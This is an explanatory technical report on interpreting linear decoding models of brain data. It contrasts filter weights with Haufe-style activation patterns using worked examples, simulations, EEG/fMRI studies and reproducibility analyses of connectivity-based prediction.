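When an equation has many solutions, people often choose the shortest one. Here that is the filter-based estimate, because any signal with w·s = y has a length of at least |y| / |w| and reaches this minimum only when it points along w. For (3, 2), the signal (0.5, −0.5) has a length of 0.71, while (1, 0) and (0, −1) both have a length of 1. The Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, a standard tool for equations with too many unknowns, gives the same solution. Haufe and colleagues warn that activation patterns generally differ from the pseudoinverse solution.

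Choosing the shortest signal is mathematically convenient, but nothing in the data-generating process favours it. Which signal is shortest also depends on the units of measurement. Suppose we record x2 in a unit one-tenth the size, so that its reading changes from 2 to 20. The exact filter becomes (1, −0.1), and the output is still 1. The shortest signal is now about (0.99, −0.10), or (0.99, −0.01) in the original units. If we instead make the original unit ten times larger, the shortest signal is about (0.01, −0.99) in the original units. Nearly all of the shortest signal is therefore in the first sensor with the smaller unit and in the second with the larger unit, although the sensors and the target are the same in both cases.

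It is also unclear which quantity to minimize. If we minimize the length of the distractor instead of the signal, we get a distractor of zero, as in the identity estimator. If we prefer a signal that appears in as few sensors as possible, (1, 0) and (0, −1) tie. Each preference is an assumption about how signals and distractors appear in the sensors, and only knowledge of the data can justify it.

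### How the input and the output vary together

The three processes look different across many inputs. If the disturbance is unrelated to the target, inputs whose output is higher by 1 differ on average in a way that depends on the process. In the first process, x1 is higher by 1 and x2 is the same. In the second, x1 is the same and x2 is lower by 1. In the third, x1 is higher by a half and x2 is lower by a half. Neither the weights nor any single input with its output contains this information.

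A sample of inputs contains the missing information, even without labels, because we can calculate each output from w·x. The covariance of each feature with the output then picks out one direction from the family. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) applies this approach to nonlinear models by regressing the inputs near a given case on the output of a local linear approximation. The method requires representative training data with enough samples near that case. The regression can become ill-posed when samples are sparse or features are numerous, so the method adds a penalty to stabilize it.

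## The activation pattern and what it recovers

Many signal directions are consistent with the same weights and output. Haufe and colleagues choose between them by requiring that whatever remains of the input after we remove the signal be uncorrelated with the output. For a given filter and data set, exactly one direction meets this condition, and that direction is the activation pattern.

### The theorem and its proof

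We write the pattern as â, because it is an estimate of the true signal direction a and may differ from it. For a model with one output, y = w·x, the theorem states that

â = Σ w / Var(y) = Cov(x, y) / Var(y)

Here Cov(x, y) is the list of each feature's covariance with the output. The proof is short if every quantity averages zero.

To show that no other direction works, suppose that â splits the input into x = â y + r, where the residual r is uncorrelated with y. Taking the covariance of both sides with y gives

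Cov(x, y) = â Var(y) + Cov(r, y) = â Var(y)

Dividing by Var(y) gives the only possible value for â. This value always works, because setting r = x − â y gives Cov(r, y) = Cov(x, y) − â Var(y) = 0. The two forms of the formula agree because y is a weighted sum of the features, so its covariance with any feature is the same weighted sum of the entries in that feature's row of Σ.

The proof requires only that the model's output varies, so the data don't have to be Gaussian, and even a useless model has exactly one pattern.

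The resulting split also meets the three conditions that were not enough to determine the signal. Since the variance of the output is wᵀ Σ w, multiplying the formula by w gives w·â = 1. The estimated signal â y therefore produces the whole output, and the residual adds nothing to it.

For a model with several outputs, the theorem reads

A = Σx W Σŝ⁻¹

Each column of W is one filter, and the matching column of A is its pattern. Σx and Σŝ are the covariance matrices of the inputs and outputs. The proof is the same, with Σŝ in place of Var(y), as long as no output is a weighted sum of the others. If the outputs are uncorrelated, each filter has the same pattern it would have alone.

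Kindermans and colleagues derive the single-output formula by requiring the signal estimator's residual to have zero covariance with the output. They must also assume that the signal is proportional to the output, because several estimators meet the covariance condition alone.

### Regressing each feature on the output

We can also find the pattern without computing Σ. For each feature xi, we look for the number c that makes c·y the best prediction of that feature. The average squared error is

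Var(xi) − 2c Cov(xi, y) + c² Var(y)

and it is lowest at c = Cov(xi, y) / Var(y), which is the feature's entry in the pattern. An entry of 0.8 therefore means that the best straight-line prediction of the sensor rises by 0.8 when the output rises by 1.

The sensor projections described earlier are regressions of this kind. In *Single-trial detection in EEG and MEG*, Parra, Alvino and colleagues (2003) treat the classifier's output as a source. (MEG, magnetoencephalography, records the magnetic fields of brain activity.) Nobody can observe the source's contribution to a sensor in isolation, so they assume that everything else in the recording is uncorrelated with the source. Haufe and colleagues credit the regression method to *Recipes for the linear analysis of EEG* and show that it gives exactly the pattern in their theorem. *Correlated Components Analysis* (2018), which presents a method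 for extracting reliable signals from many channels, likewise defines its forward model as the projection that best recovers the measurements from the extracted components.

### The pattern in the earlier examples

In the running example, Σ has rows (5, 4) and (4, 4). Multiplying it by w = (1, −1) gives (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0). The output is t, which has variance 1, so the pattern is also (1, 0). For the readings (3, 2), the estimated signal is (1, 0) and the residual is (2, 2), which match the true signal and distractor.

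The three processes that shared this filter now have different patterns, because their sensors vary together in different ways:

| Readings | Rows of Σ | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = t + e, x2 = e | (5, 4), (4, 4) | (1, 0) |
| x1 = e, x2 = e − t | (4, 4), (4, 5) | (0, −1) |
| x1 = e + t/2, x2 = e − t/2 | (4.25, 3.75), (3.75, 4.25) | (0.5, −0.5) |

Each pattern equals the true signal direction. You could distinguish these processes by the variances alone, because the target adds its variance to whichever sensor records it.

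In the second example from Haufe and colleagues, the LDA weights are (1, 2) and the within-class covariance matrix has rows (1.02, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.15). Multiplying this matrix by the weights gives (0.42, 0), so the second channel, which had a misleading weight of 2, now has a value of zero.

The pattern can be computed from the covariance within each class or from that of all the data together. If the classes are of equal size, the difference between them adds 2.25 to the variance of x1 in the data as a whole. The product then changes from (0.42, 0) to (2.67, 0), which has the same direction. *Bayesian Inference of Psychometric Variables From Brain and Behavior* (2026) notes that for LDA this choice affects only the scale of the output. For other filters, it can also change the direction of the pattern. With the weights (1, 0), the pattern is (1, −0.29) from the covariance within each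 class but (1, −0.09) from that of all the data.

The formula also implies that the filter itself can serve as a map exactly when w is an eigenvector of Σ, meaning that multiplying w by Σ leaves its direction unchanged. The filter (1, −1) meets this condition in the last row of the table, where Σw is 0.5 times w. Principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for the directions of greatest variance, always meets it, and *Correlated Components Analysis* notes that PCA users customarily inspect the weights directly. Uncorrelated channels, the condition that Haufe and colleagues give, are not quite enough. In that case, the pattern multiplies each weight by its channel's variance, which preserves the zeros and signs of the weights but preserves their proportions only if the nonzero weights belong to channels of equal variance.

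### For least squares, the pattern is the covariance with the target

The least-squares weights are w = Σ⁻¹ Cov(x, t). Putting them into the formula for the pattern gives

â = Σ Σ⁻¹ Cov(x, t) / Var(y) = Cov(x, t) / Var(y)

The two matrices cancel, leaving only each feature's covariance with the target. An analyst could have computed this map one channel at a time without fitting a model. For LDA, which is least squares with suitably coded labels, the pattern is proportional to the difference between the class means. A researcher would get the same map by averaging the recordings in each condition and subtracting. Gjølbye and colleagues note that the pattern of LDA without a penalty completely removes the influence of suppressor variables. This happens because a suppressor has the same mean in both classes.

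This result is awkward for a method meant to make multivariate models interpretable. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that least squares improves the prediction of the target but adds nothing to what analyzing each channel separately can show. All the information about how the channels combine to predict the target is in the weights, and converting them to a pattern removes it.

The result also holds when the model is imperfect. If each sensor in the running example has independent noise of variance 1 in addition to the shared disturbance, Σ has rows (6, 4) and (4, 5), and the weights are (5, −4)/14, or about (0.36, −0.29). The output is then

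y = (5t + e + 5n1 − 4n2) / 14

where n1 and n2 are the independent noises. The distractor e has leaked into the output, so we might expect x2 to appear in the pattern. But x2 also contains n2, which enters the output with the opposite sign. The two contributions to the covariance of x2 with y are 4/14 and −4/14, and they cancel.

The pattern here is (2.8, 0), which has the right direction but almost three times the true length, because calculating it involves dividing by the output's variance, which is only 0.36. A less accurate least-squares model of the same data has a longer pattern, so only the relative sizes of the entries can be compared between models.

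### When the pattern still adds something

The shortcut requires a known target t. Many methods search for a factor without one, for example by looking for combinations of channels that are statistically independent of each other or that oscillate strongly at some frequency. The extracted output then has to replace t in the correlation with the channels. Haufe and colleagues add that estimating the factor first and its pattern afterwards has computational advantages over estimating both at once.

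When labels are scarce, covariance with the output can be estimated from more data than covariance with the target, because it can also use unlabelled inputs. On new data the two maps may not agree exactly, even for least squares, because the cancellation requires the same covariance matrix in training and in the conversion.

The pattern also adds information when the model being studied is not a least-squares fit. Comparing the pattern with the covariance map then shows whether the model's output varies with something besides the target.

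Haufe and colleagues also use the theorem in reverse. If an earlier study or a physical model provides the pattern, the filter is w = Σ⁻¹ â Var(y), with Σ from the new recording. Suppose the signal direction is still (1, 0), but the disturbance now reaches x2 at double strength. Σ then has rows (5, 8) and (8, 16), and the formula gives (1, −1/2), the exact filter for the new disturbance. This method needs no labels from the new recording, as long as the signal direction has stayed the same.

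### When the distractor varies with the target

The theorem requires a residual that is uncorrelated with the output, and we can always choose â to meet this requirement. The true distractor may still vary with the target. A filter has only one corresponding forward model, but Haufe and colleagues warn that this doesn't make the extracted factor or its pattern correct.

In 2002, Parra and colleagues worked out what happens when several events occur together, each with its own effect on the sensors. The pattern is then a sum of the directions of all the events, each multiplied by its covariance with the output and divided by the output's variance. With an exact filter and one distractor, this becomes

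â = a + b Cov(t, e) / Var(t)

If Cov(t, e) = 0.5 in the running example, the pattern is (1, 0) + 0.5 (1, 1) = (1.5, 0.5). The second sensor has a positive entry, although t still enters only x1. The filter (1, −1) still recovers t without error, so checking the model's accuracy would not reveal the problem. A negative covariance can make the pattern more misleading. If Cov(t, e) = −1, the pattern is (0, −1), so x1 has an entry of zero even though it is the only sensor that t enters.

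The pattern (1.5, 0.5) describes the data correctly, because x2 rises with the target, and someone who saw only x2 could use it to make a slightly better guess at t. We can write e as 0.5 t + e′, where e′ is uncorrelated with t, and the readings become (1.5, 0.5) t + (1, 1) e′. A distractor is defined as something that carries no information about the target, so only e′ qualifies. Haufe and colleagues take this view and consider such maps interpretable, since correlated processes are statistically dependent.

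But a surgeon wants to know where a function is located, and (1.5, 0.5) could be badly misleading about that. Two processes may be correlated because they normally occur together in the brain or because the experiment pairs them. In one of the tasks that Parra and colleagues analysed, subjects pressed the left button when a target appeared on the left of the screen and the right button when it appeared on the right. A pattern for the button press could therefore include activity from seeing the target. Haufe and colleagues write that data analysis cannot distinguish the two kinds of correlation. A better experiment could, for example by assigning the left button to targets on the right in half of the trials.

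Extracting the distractor as a second output helps if we know how to do it. In the running example, the filter (0, 1) reads e from x2. With both filters in W, the theorem gives the patterns (1, 0) for t and (1, 1) for e, even with Cov(t, e) = 0.5. This works because the factor Σŝ⁻¹ turns each column of A into the coefficients of a regression on all the outputs together, so the pattern for t describes how the sensors vary with t while e stays fixed.

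This correction depends heavily on the choice of the second output. Suppose an analyst uses the filter (1, 0) instead, which reads t + e. The pattern for the first output changes to (0, −1), even though the first filter and the data are the same. This is because if t rises while t + e stays fixed, e must fall, and x2 falls with it. With as many outputs as features, A is the inverse of Wᵀ, and the covariance of the data no longer enters the calculation. The validity of the patterns then depends on the assumptions that produced the full set of filters.

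### What a penalty on the weights does to the pattern

Ridge regression adds a penalty of λ times the squared length of w to the average squared error. The weights become (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Cov(x, t), where I is the identity matrix. In the running example without sensor noise, a penalty of λ = 1 gives w = (5, −4)/14. The output is (5t + e)/14, which contains some of the distractor. Multiplying Σ by the weights gives (9, 4)/14, so the pattern's entries are in the ratio 9 to 4. In the pattern, the second sensor has almost half the strength of the first, although it contains nothing about the target.

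Least squares gave these same weights for the sensors with independent noise, where the second entry of the pattern was zero because the noise in x2 offset the leaked distractor. Here x2 contains no such noise, so the leaked distractor makes the second entry nonzero. Two models with identical weights can therefore have different patterns if their data differ.

The following table shows the effect of stronger penalties.

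| Penalty λ | Weights, scaled so that w1 = 1 | Pattern, scaled so that its first entry is 1 | Correlation of the output with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | (1, −0.8) | (1, 0.44) | 0.93 |
| 10 | (1, −0.29) | (1, 0.74) | 0.57 |
| Very large | (1, 0) | (1, 0.8) | 0.45 |

As the penalty grows, the weights get closer to the true signal direction. The pattern moves away from it, though it still describes the model's output correctly. An analyst who chose the model with the most plausible weights would therefore choose the worst one. The input's covariance with the target stays at (1, 0) throughout, so it is the better choice for locating a known target.

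Under a very strong penalty, the pattern approaches Σ Cov(x, t), which is (5, 4) here. For LDA, Haufe and colleagues describe this limit as the difference between the class means, smoothed by the data covariance.

A penalty can only do harm in the example because we assume that we know Σ exactly. With many channels and few observations, however, an unpenalized model fits chance patterns in its sample, and a moderate penalty usually improves its predictions on new data. Haufe and colleagues argue that the quality of the pattern depends on how accurately the model extracts the factor, whatever the filter looks like. Analysts should therefore choose the penalty that gives the best predictions on data outside the training set.

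### Sparse weights and sparse patterns

Some penalties produce sparse weights, with many exact zeros. The most common is the L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. Sparse weights don't reliably identify the channels that matter, because the channels a filter uses can differ from the channels that contain its output. In the running example, the filter (0, 1) uses only x2, but its output e is present in both sensors and has the pattern (1, 1). The filter (1, −1) uses both sensors, but the pattern of its output is (1, 0), which covers only x1.

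Redundant channels make the problem worse. Suppose a third sensor, x3, duplicates x1. The filters (1, −1, 0), (0, −1, 1) and (0.5, −1, 0.5) all output t, and the absolute values of each filter's weights sum to 2, so an L1 penalty does not favor any of them. All three filters have the same pattern, (1, 0, 1), which correctly shows the target in both x1 and x3.

The same example supports an objection to the method. *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) points out that the pattern depends on the weights only through the predictions, and criticizes the conversion for obscuring this. Its analysis includes image models whose weights are fixed at zero in large areas that differ greatly from one model to the next. Each model ignores the areas where its weights are zero, but its pattern can still have large entries there if those areas vary with the output.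 With the filter (1, −1, 0), for instance, the third sensor has a pattern entry of 1, even though disconnecting it would not change the output.

*Generalizing, Decoding, and Optimizing Support Vector Machine Classification* (2018) makes a related criticism about classifiers of brain recordings. The processing may give a very high weight to the one feature that best separates the classes, and multiplying by the covariance matrix then blurs this information over all sensors and time points. The blurring makes it harder to see which features the classifier uses, but it helps show where the activity appears, since neighbouring electrodes and time points really do share it.

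A researcher who expects a factor to appear in only a few channels can apply that assumption to the pattern instead of the weights. Haufe and colleagues do this by adding an L1 penalty to the regression of the features on the output. With a single output, the penalty moves each feature's covariance towards zero by a fixed amount, and sets any covariance smaller than that amount to zero. In the ridge example with λ = 1, the covariances are 0.64 and 0.29. A reduction of 0.3 would remove the false entry for x2, but it would also remove a real signal of the same size, so the penalty's usefulness depends on whether the factor does appear in only a few channels. *Bayesian Inference of Psychometric Variables From Brain and Behavior* also starts with a forward model, a sparse model of the brain sources behind a contrast between conditions, and uses the covariance matrix to convert that contrast into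 decoding weights.

### Why covariance and correlation maps differ

The least-squares pattern is a covariance map. Plotting correlations instead removes the units but distorts the relative signal strengths, because correlation divides each covariance by the feature's standard deviation, which includes the feature's noise. Suppose two sensors record the target at the same strength. The first also records the disturbance, so it reads t + e and has a variance of 5. The second has only a little noise of its own, with a total variance of 1.25. Both have a covariance of 1 with the target, but their correlations are 0.45 and 0.89, so the correlation map makes the signal look half as strong in the first sensor.

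Haufe and colleagues show this effect in a simulation on a grid of sensors. The signal is equally strong in two corners, and a distractor overlaps it in one of them. The correlation with the class label drops sharply in the overlapped corner, while the covariance recovers the signal in both. A correlation map is still safer than the weights, because it changes only the relative sizes of the covariances. Each feature's correlation has the same sign as its covariance and is zero exactly when the covariance is zero.

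A very large artifact in one channel can dominate a covariance map even when it is barely correlated with the target. Suppose a brain signal has a standard deviation of 1 microvolt and a correlation of 0.9 with the target, while eye blinks in another channel have a standard deviation of 100 microvolts and a correlation of 0.05. Chance alone often produces a correlation as large as 0.05 in a sample of 400 observations. If the target has a variance of 1, the covariance is 0.9 for the brain signal and 5 for the blinks. Haufe and colleagues say that this result is not technically wrong, but they consider it reasonable to use correlation instead when a researcher wants to highlight only channels closely related to the task.

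The features' units can also determine whether the covariances need rescaling. EEG electrodes all measure voltage, so their covariances are comparable. If the features are a patient's age, body weight and blood pressure, recording body weight in grams instead of kilograms multiplies its covariance with the output by 1,000. Dividing each covariance by the feature's standard deviation removes this dependence on units. The feature importance ranking measure (FIRM), which Haufe and colleagues discuss as a generalization of the pattern, also removes it. FIRM measures how much the expected output changes as one feature varies over its usual range. For a linear relation between feature and output, this is the size of their covariance divided by the feature's standard deviation, so FIRM ranks features by the strength of their correlation with the output.

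## Filters and patterns compared on brain data

The algebra shows that a filter can differ from the signal direction by any amount, but it doesn't show how much the two differ in data with dozens of correlated channels. Measuring the difference requires knowing the true pattern, which researchers don't know for a living brain, so Haufe and colleagues began with simulated data.

### A simulation with a known answer

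Haufe and colleagues used 64 channels in an 8-by-8 grid for the simulation in which correlation maps understated the signal. The signal appeared with opposite signs in the upper left and lower left corners, and the distractor appeared in the upper left and upper right corners. The mixture was 10% signal, 60% distractor and 30% noise. They generated 100 data sets of 1,000 samples each. The noise was correlated across channels, with a new random covariance matrix for each data set.

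The task was to tell two classes apart. They set the signal's strength in each sample to the class label (1 or −1) plus random variation with the same variance as the label, so even a filter that recovered the signal exactly would have correlated with the label at only 0.71. They fitted logistic regression, a linear classifier that estimates class probabilities, three times: with no penalty, an L1 penalty and an L2 penalty (as in ridge regression). They then converted each filter to a pattern and correlated every map with the true signal pattern across the channels.

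| Map | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Activation patterns of all three classifiers | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Covariance of each channel with the label | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Correlation of each channel with the label | 0.87 |
| Filter, L2 penalty | 0.76 |
| Filter, L1 penalty | 0.65 |
| Filter, no penalty | 0.44 |

The unpenalized filter has a correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern, so the two share about a fifth of their variation across channels. The three filters look very different from one another, although their patterns are nearly the same. The covariance map matches the true pattern as well as the filters' patterns do. This wasn't guaranteed for logistic regression, because the covariance map and the pattern are exactly proportional only for least squares.

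Haufe and colleagues also ran a version of the simulation without labels. They used independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent factors, and the pattern of the extracted factor again resembled the true pattern. But they chose the factor that best matched the simulated signal, which an analyst with real data could not do.

All the filters had large weights in the upper right corner, where there was only distractor. These weights were highly stable across data sets, and Haufe and colleagues note that they would have been significantly different from zero in a statistical test. Testing the weights for significance therefore doesn't protect a researcher from mistaking distractor for signal.

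This result depends heavily on the simulation's design. The distractor makes up six times as much of the data as the signal and overlaps it. Without the overlap, the two patterns would have been orthogonal, and cancelling the distractor would not in itself have required any weight in the upper right corner. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that the false patch comes from their choice of distractor. The design also favours the patterns, because the data follow a linear forward model, the distractor is independent of the signal and there are plenty of samples. The simulation shows that the conversion works well when its assumptions hold, but not how often real recordings contain such a distractor.

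The filters also varied much more than the patterns across the 100 data sets. This is also partly a result of the design, since filters depend on the noise covariance and each data set had a new one. Haufe and colleagues say that in practice they often see considerably different filters but fairly stable patterns from a single person in a single session, though they give no figures.

### Recordings without a known answer

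Haufe and colleagues tested whether the maps from real EEG were physically plausible. They analysed five minutes of recordings from 59 electrodes on a person sitting relaxed, with eyes closed, in a car with the engine off. They searched for combinations of electrodes with a strong peak in the alpha band (8 to 13 Hz) and kept the best five. For each filter and each pattern, they then looked for the single small current source in a model head whose scalp voltages best matched the map.

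A single source explained the patterns almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98. For the filters, the correlations were only 0.27 to 0.56, and the best-fitting sources lay as close to the surface of the brain as the search allowed.

This is indirect evidence, because nobody knows where the five rhythms came from. The fit measures how closely a map resembles the voltages that one small source would produce. A filter isn't a map of voltages, so a poor fit doesn't mean the filter is wrong. Haufe and colleagues call the procedure conceptually wrong for filters and include it only as a demonstration. A good fit shows that a single source could have produced the pattern, but the pattern of any other single source would fit equally well. The conversion also accounts for some of the smoothness, because neighbouring electrodes record similar voltages, and multiplying almost any set of weights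 by the covariance matrix of those voltages gives a fairly smooth map.

The locations are better evidence, though they come from one recording of one person. The patterns led to two sources in the central areas and three at the back of the head, which agrees with earlier research on alpha rhythms in the motor and visual systems. The filters had their largest weights over the central areas for all five components, so someone using them to locate the sources would have put the three visual rhythms in the wrong place.

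The last example from Haufe and colleagues combines fMRI with recordings from an electrode in the visual cortex of an anaesthetized macaque. They looked for the voxels, electrical frequencies and time lags that together gave the strongest correlation between the two kinds of measurement. The filters were noisy but not badly misleading. Their largest weights were near the electrode, at high frequencies and at a lag of about five seconds, as earlier studies would suggest. The patterns were smoother, followed the layers of the cortex and showed the known later dip in the blood response more clearly. They judged the patterns by eye against known physiology.

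### When the weights do resemble the signal

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, object that the examples of Haufe and colleagues are special cases with weak signals. They took a five-minute resting recording from 38 usable electrodes inside the skull of a patient with epilepsy, divided it into trials of two imaginary conditions, A and B, and added an artificial one-second response to some channels in the A trials. The noise was therefore real, but they knew exactly where the signal was. They varied the signal's strength in 15 steps and the number of channels containing it from 2 to 38, giving 285 combinations.

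They trained two linear classifiers. A support vector machine (SVM) chooses the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes. Sparse multiple kernel learning (MKL) weights whole channels and tends to drop many of them. Both ranked some channels without signal too high, but only when the signal was weak. Such channels seldom reached the top ten, and MKL had fewer of them than the SVM.

Testing each channel separately also produced errors. In 60% of the combinations, the tests found every channel with signal, but at high signal strengths they also picked out channels without signal. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda conclude that their correction for multiple tests was too lax. But that correction limits the proportion of false positives among the significant results, so a few false positives should be expected when many channels are significant.

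They also compared the weights with the planted signal using cosine similarity, which is 1 for maps with the same direction and 0 for orthogonal ones. For individual time points in each channel, the average was 0.66 for the SVM and 0.58 for MKL. For whole channels, it was 0.84 for the SVM and 0.72 for MKL.

The figures for whole channels are less impressive than they look, because neither the channel scores nor the planted responses have negative values, so even unrelated maps will be fairly similar. If the responses are equally large, a useless map that gives all 38 channels the same score has a similarity of √(m/38) when m channels contain signal. This averages 0.69 over the combinations in the study. Scores without a sign also can't reveal weights with the wrong sign.

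The best least-squares filter points along Σn⁻¹ a, and doubling a doesn't change that direction, so it is not obvious why signal strength matters. One likely reason is that an SVM's weights depend on the gap between the classes. Suppose x1 = g t + e and x2 = e, where t is 1 or −1, e takes values between −2 and 2, and g is the signal strength. An SVM that separates the classes completely has weights along the line between their closest points. For g up to 4, these weights are proportional to (1, −1), as with least squares. For g = 10, the closest points are (8, −2) and (−8, 2), and the weights are proportional to (1, −0.25). When the classes are far apart, the widest gap no longer requires cancelling the disturbance completely, so the weights turn towards the signal. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda did not test this explanation, but it fits their finding that false positives disappear at high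 signal strengths.

The two studies also differ in their noise. Haufe and colleagues chose a distractor that overlaps the signal. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda placed the signal without regard to channel position and left the correlations in the recording unchanged. They expect noise to be smoother across space in fMRI and suggest repeating the simulation on fMRI data.

I think the results are compatible, because weights resemble the signal only when cancelling noise brings little benefit. A researcher can't tell from the weights whether that is the case. The SVM weights were most accurate for strong signals spread over many channels, but Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda report that in real recordings of this type only about 2 to 20% of channels respond to a given condition. MKL did better with such sparse signals, provided that they were strong. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda acknowledge that it is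 hard to tell which case a real data set belongs to, and they recommend combining tests of single channels with both kinds of classifier. They give no results for activation patterns, so the study doesn't show whether converting the weights to patterns would have helped.

### Do two samples give the same map?

When the correct map is unknown, researchers can at least check whether a map stays the same when they repeat the analysis on other people. Several groups have done this for models that predict behaviour from functional connectivity, the correlation over time between the activity of two brain regions. They call the activation pattern "Haufe-transformed weights" and measure agreement between maps with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is 1 for identical maps and around 0 for unrelated ones.

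Tian and Zalesky (2021), in *Machine learning prediction of cognition from functional connectivity*, drew 400 unrelated young adults from a large brain-imaging project, split them in half and trained a model on each half. They repeated this 100 times. Each model used 70,500 connections to predict one of three cognitive measures. Chen, Ooi and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability*, ran a similar test on 5,260 children, with 87,571 connections and 36 measures of cognition, personality and mental health. The table shows the average ICC for kernel ridge regression, a form of penalized linear regression that both teams used.

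| Study | People per half | Predicted measure | Weights | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and Zalesky | 200 | Fluid intelligence | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Tian and Zalesky | 200 | Crystallized intelligence | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Tian and Zalesky | 200 | Overall cognition | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Chen and colleagues | about 2,630 | Cognition | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Chen and colleagues | about 2,630 | Personality | 0.09 | 0.57 |
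| Chen and colleagues | about 2,630 | Mental health | 0.08 | 0.53 |

The patterns are more reproducible than the weights in every row. Chen and colleagues' patterns from 200 people per half were more reproducible than their weights from 2,630. The other linear models they tried had even less reproducible weights, with ICCs of 0.08 or lower.

In small samples, though, the patterns are not reproducible enough to locate anything. In a typical split for fluid intelligence, Tian and Zalesky found that the pattern pointed to the temporal cortex in one half of the sample and to the prefrontal cortex and striatum in the other. Converting the weights to patterns also made the agreement between halves less predictable, raising the standard deviation of the ICC across splits from 0.08 to 0.30 for fluid intelligence. For predicting sex, it slightly lowered the average ICC of kernel ridge regression,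 from 0.48 to 0.44.

How closely the weights agree depends heavily on which samples are compared. Many earlier studies compared weights from different rounds of cross-validation, in which a model is trained repeatedly with a different part of the data left out each time. In ten-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight-ninths of their people. Tian and Zalesky got an ICC above 0.98 this way for ridge regression, although the weights from separate groups of people agreed poorly.

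The two studies disagree about the simplest alternative, a separate statistic for each connection. Tian and Zalesky rank these statistics as the most reproducible maps in their study, although their ICC is below 0.4. Chen and colleagues find them less reproducible than patterns, at 0.58 for cognition, 0.28 for personality and 0.25 for mental health. They describe this result as consistent with the earlier study, but it contradicts Tian and Zalesky's ranking.

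It is surprising that patterns could do better than these statistics, since for unpenalized least squares the pattern is just the covariance with the target. Chen and colleagues suggest that the penalty pulls predictions towards the average, which may make them more stable than the measured behaviour. The covariance matrix may also explain the result. As the ridge example showed, a very strong penalty in effect multiplies the covariance map by Σ, which has rows (5, 4) and (4, 4) in the running example. If the target is unrelated to both sensors, its covariance with them might by chance be proportional to (1, 0) in one half of the sample and (0, 1) in the other. These maps do not overlap, but multiplying them by Σ gives (5, 4) and (4, 4), which point in almost the same direction. If the second covariance were (0, −1) instead, the patterns would be almost exact opposites.

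The conversion can therefore make unrelated maps agree or disagree strongly, which might be why the ICC varied so much more for patterns in the smaller study. Over many independent samples, these chance agreements and disagreements would cancel out, so the positive averages are evidence of a real relation to the target. But the size of the ICC may depend heavily on correlations among the connections that have nothing to do with behaviour.

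### Why a reproducible map can still be wrong

Chen and colleagues also prove that reproducibility is necessary for a correct map but not sufficient. Let f be the true map, f_S the map estimated from sample S, and f̄ the average of the estimates over all possible samples. The expected squared error then has two parts:

E|f_S − f|² = |f̄ − f|² + E|f_S − f̄|²

The first part is the error that remains however many samples we average. The second is the variation between samples, which is all that reproducibility measures. The paper gives the example of a penalty so strong that it pushes every weight to zero. The map is then the same in every sample but contains no information.

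The running example shows the same thing without a penalty. Least squares gives the weights (1, −1) in every sample, so the second part is zero. The correct map of where the target is present is (1, 0), so the first part is 1. The low reproducibility of weights in connectivity studies is therefore a separate problem from the one that Haufe and colleagues describe. Larger samples would eventually make the weights reproducible, but they would still be a misleading map of the signal.

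Patterns can also be wrong in the same way in every sample if the distractor varies with the target. Head motion may be such a distractor in connectivity studies. If children with lower test scores also move more in the scanner, a connection that records only motion will have a nonzero pattern value in every large sample. Both research groups tried to reduce the effects of motion, but a high ICC can't show that they succeeded.

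Prediction accuracy also provides some evidence. Chen and colleagues found that the better-predicted of the 36 measures had more reproducible patterns (correlation 0.78). They also show that if the true relation is linear, the prediction error is the unavoidable noise plus a term that grows with the error in the weights. They therefore suggest considering accuracy and reproducibility together. But in this argument, the true map is either the weights of the best predictor or those weights multiplied by Σ. Under the first definition, the correct map in the running example is the misleading weights (1, −1). Under the second, it is the covariance with the target, which can include motion.

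A very weak model can also produce a reproducible pattern. The kernel ridge model's predictions of mental health had an average correlation of only 0.07 with the children's scores, so they accounted for about half a percent of the variance. The ICC of the patterns was still 0.53.

Later studies have adopted the conversion with varying caution. *Neuroanatomy Reflects Individual Variability in Impulsivity in Youth* uses it to make weights more interpretable and reliable. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* justifies it with a two-connection example much like the one used in this report, and averages the resulting maps over 40 splits of the data. *Task-guided generative adversarial networks for synthesizing and augmenting structural connectivity matrices* finds that one way of adding artificial training data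 gives more stable weights than another, but repeats the warning that stable weights need not identify the truly predictive connections.

*Multilayer meta-matching* shows how hard it is to test more than reproducibility with real data. The paper examined whether training a model on other data sets first would distort its map. This required a correct map for comparison, so the paper used the pattern of a model trained on all the people in the target data set as a "pseudo ground truth". The comparison can reveal a distortion caused by the earlier training, but not an error that the two maps share, such as one caused by head motion throughout the data set.

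## Whether a feature that only cancels noise is important

Whether a map is correct depends on what it should show. In the running example, the sensor x2 records only the disturbance. It has a weight of −1 and an entry of 0 in the activation pattern, and researchers disagree about which number better describes its importance. Most of the dispute concerns feature attributions, which give each input feature a score meant to measure how much it matters to a prediction.

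### Suppressor variables in regression

Horst introduced the term "suppressor variable" in 1941. *Graphical Views of Suppression and Multicollinearity in Multiple Linear Regression* (Friedman and Wall, 2005) lists three properties of such a predictor: it has no correlation with the outcome, it is correlated with another predictor, and it increases the variance that the regression explains. The sensor x2 fits this description, since adding it raises the explained share of the target's variance from 20% to 100%.

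Psychologists hoped to use suppressors to improve their measurements. For example, if some people answer a questionnaire to look good, a regression might use a separate measure of that tendency to subtract its effect. The attempts were disappointing, and Wiggins concluded in 1973 that the evidence for useful suppressors was not impressive. Haufe and colleagues (2024) write that suppressors are widespread in real data, but they support this with examples rather than counts. In one example, a disease affects blood pressure but is unrelated to age. Blood pressure also rises with age, so a model that predicts the disease from blood pressure may use age to correct for that rise.

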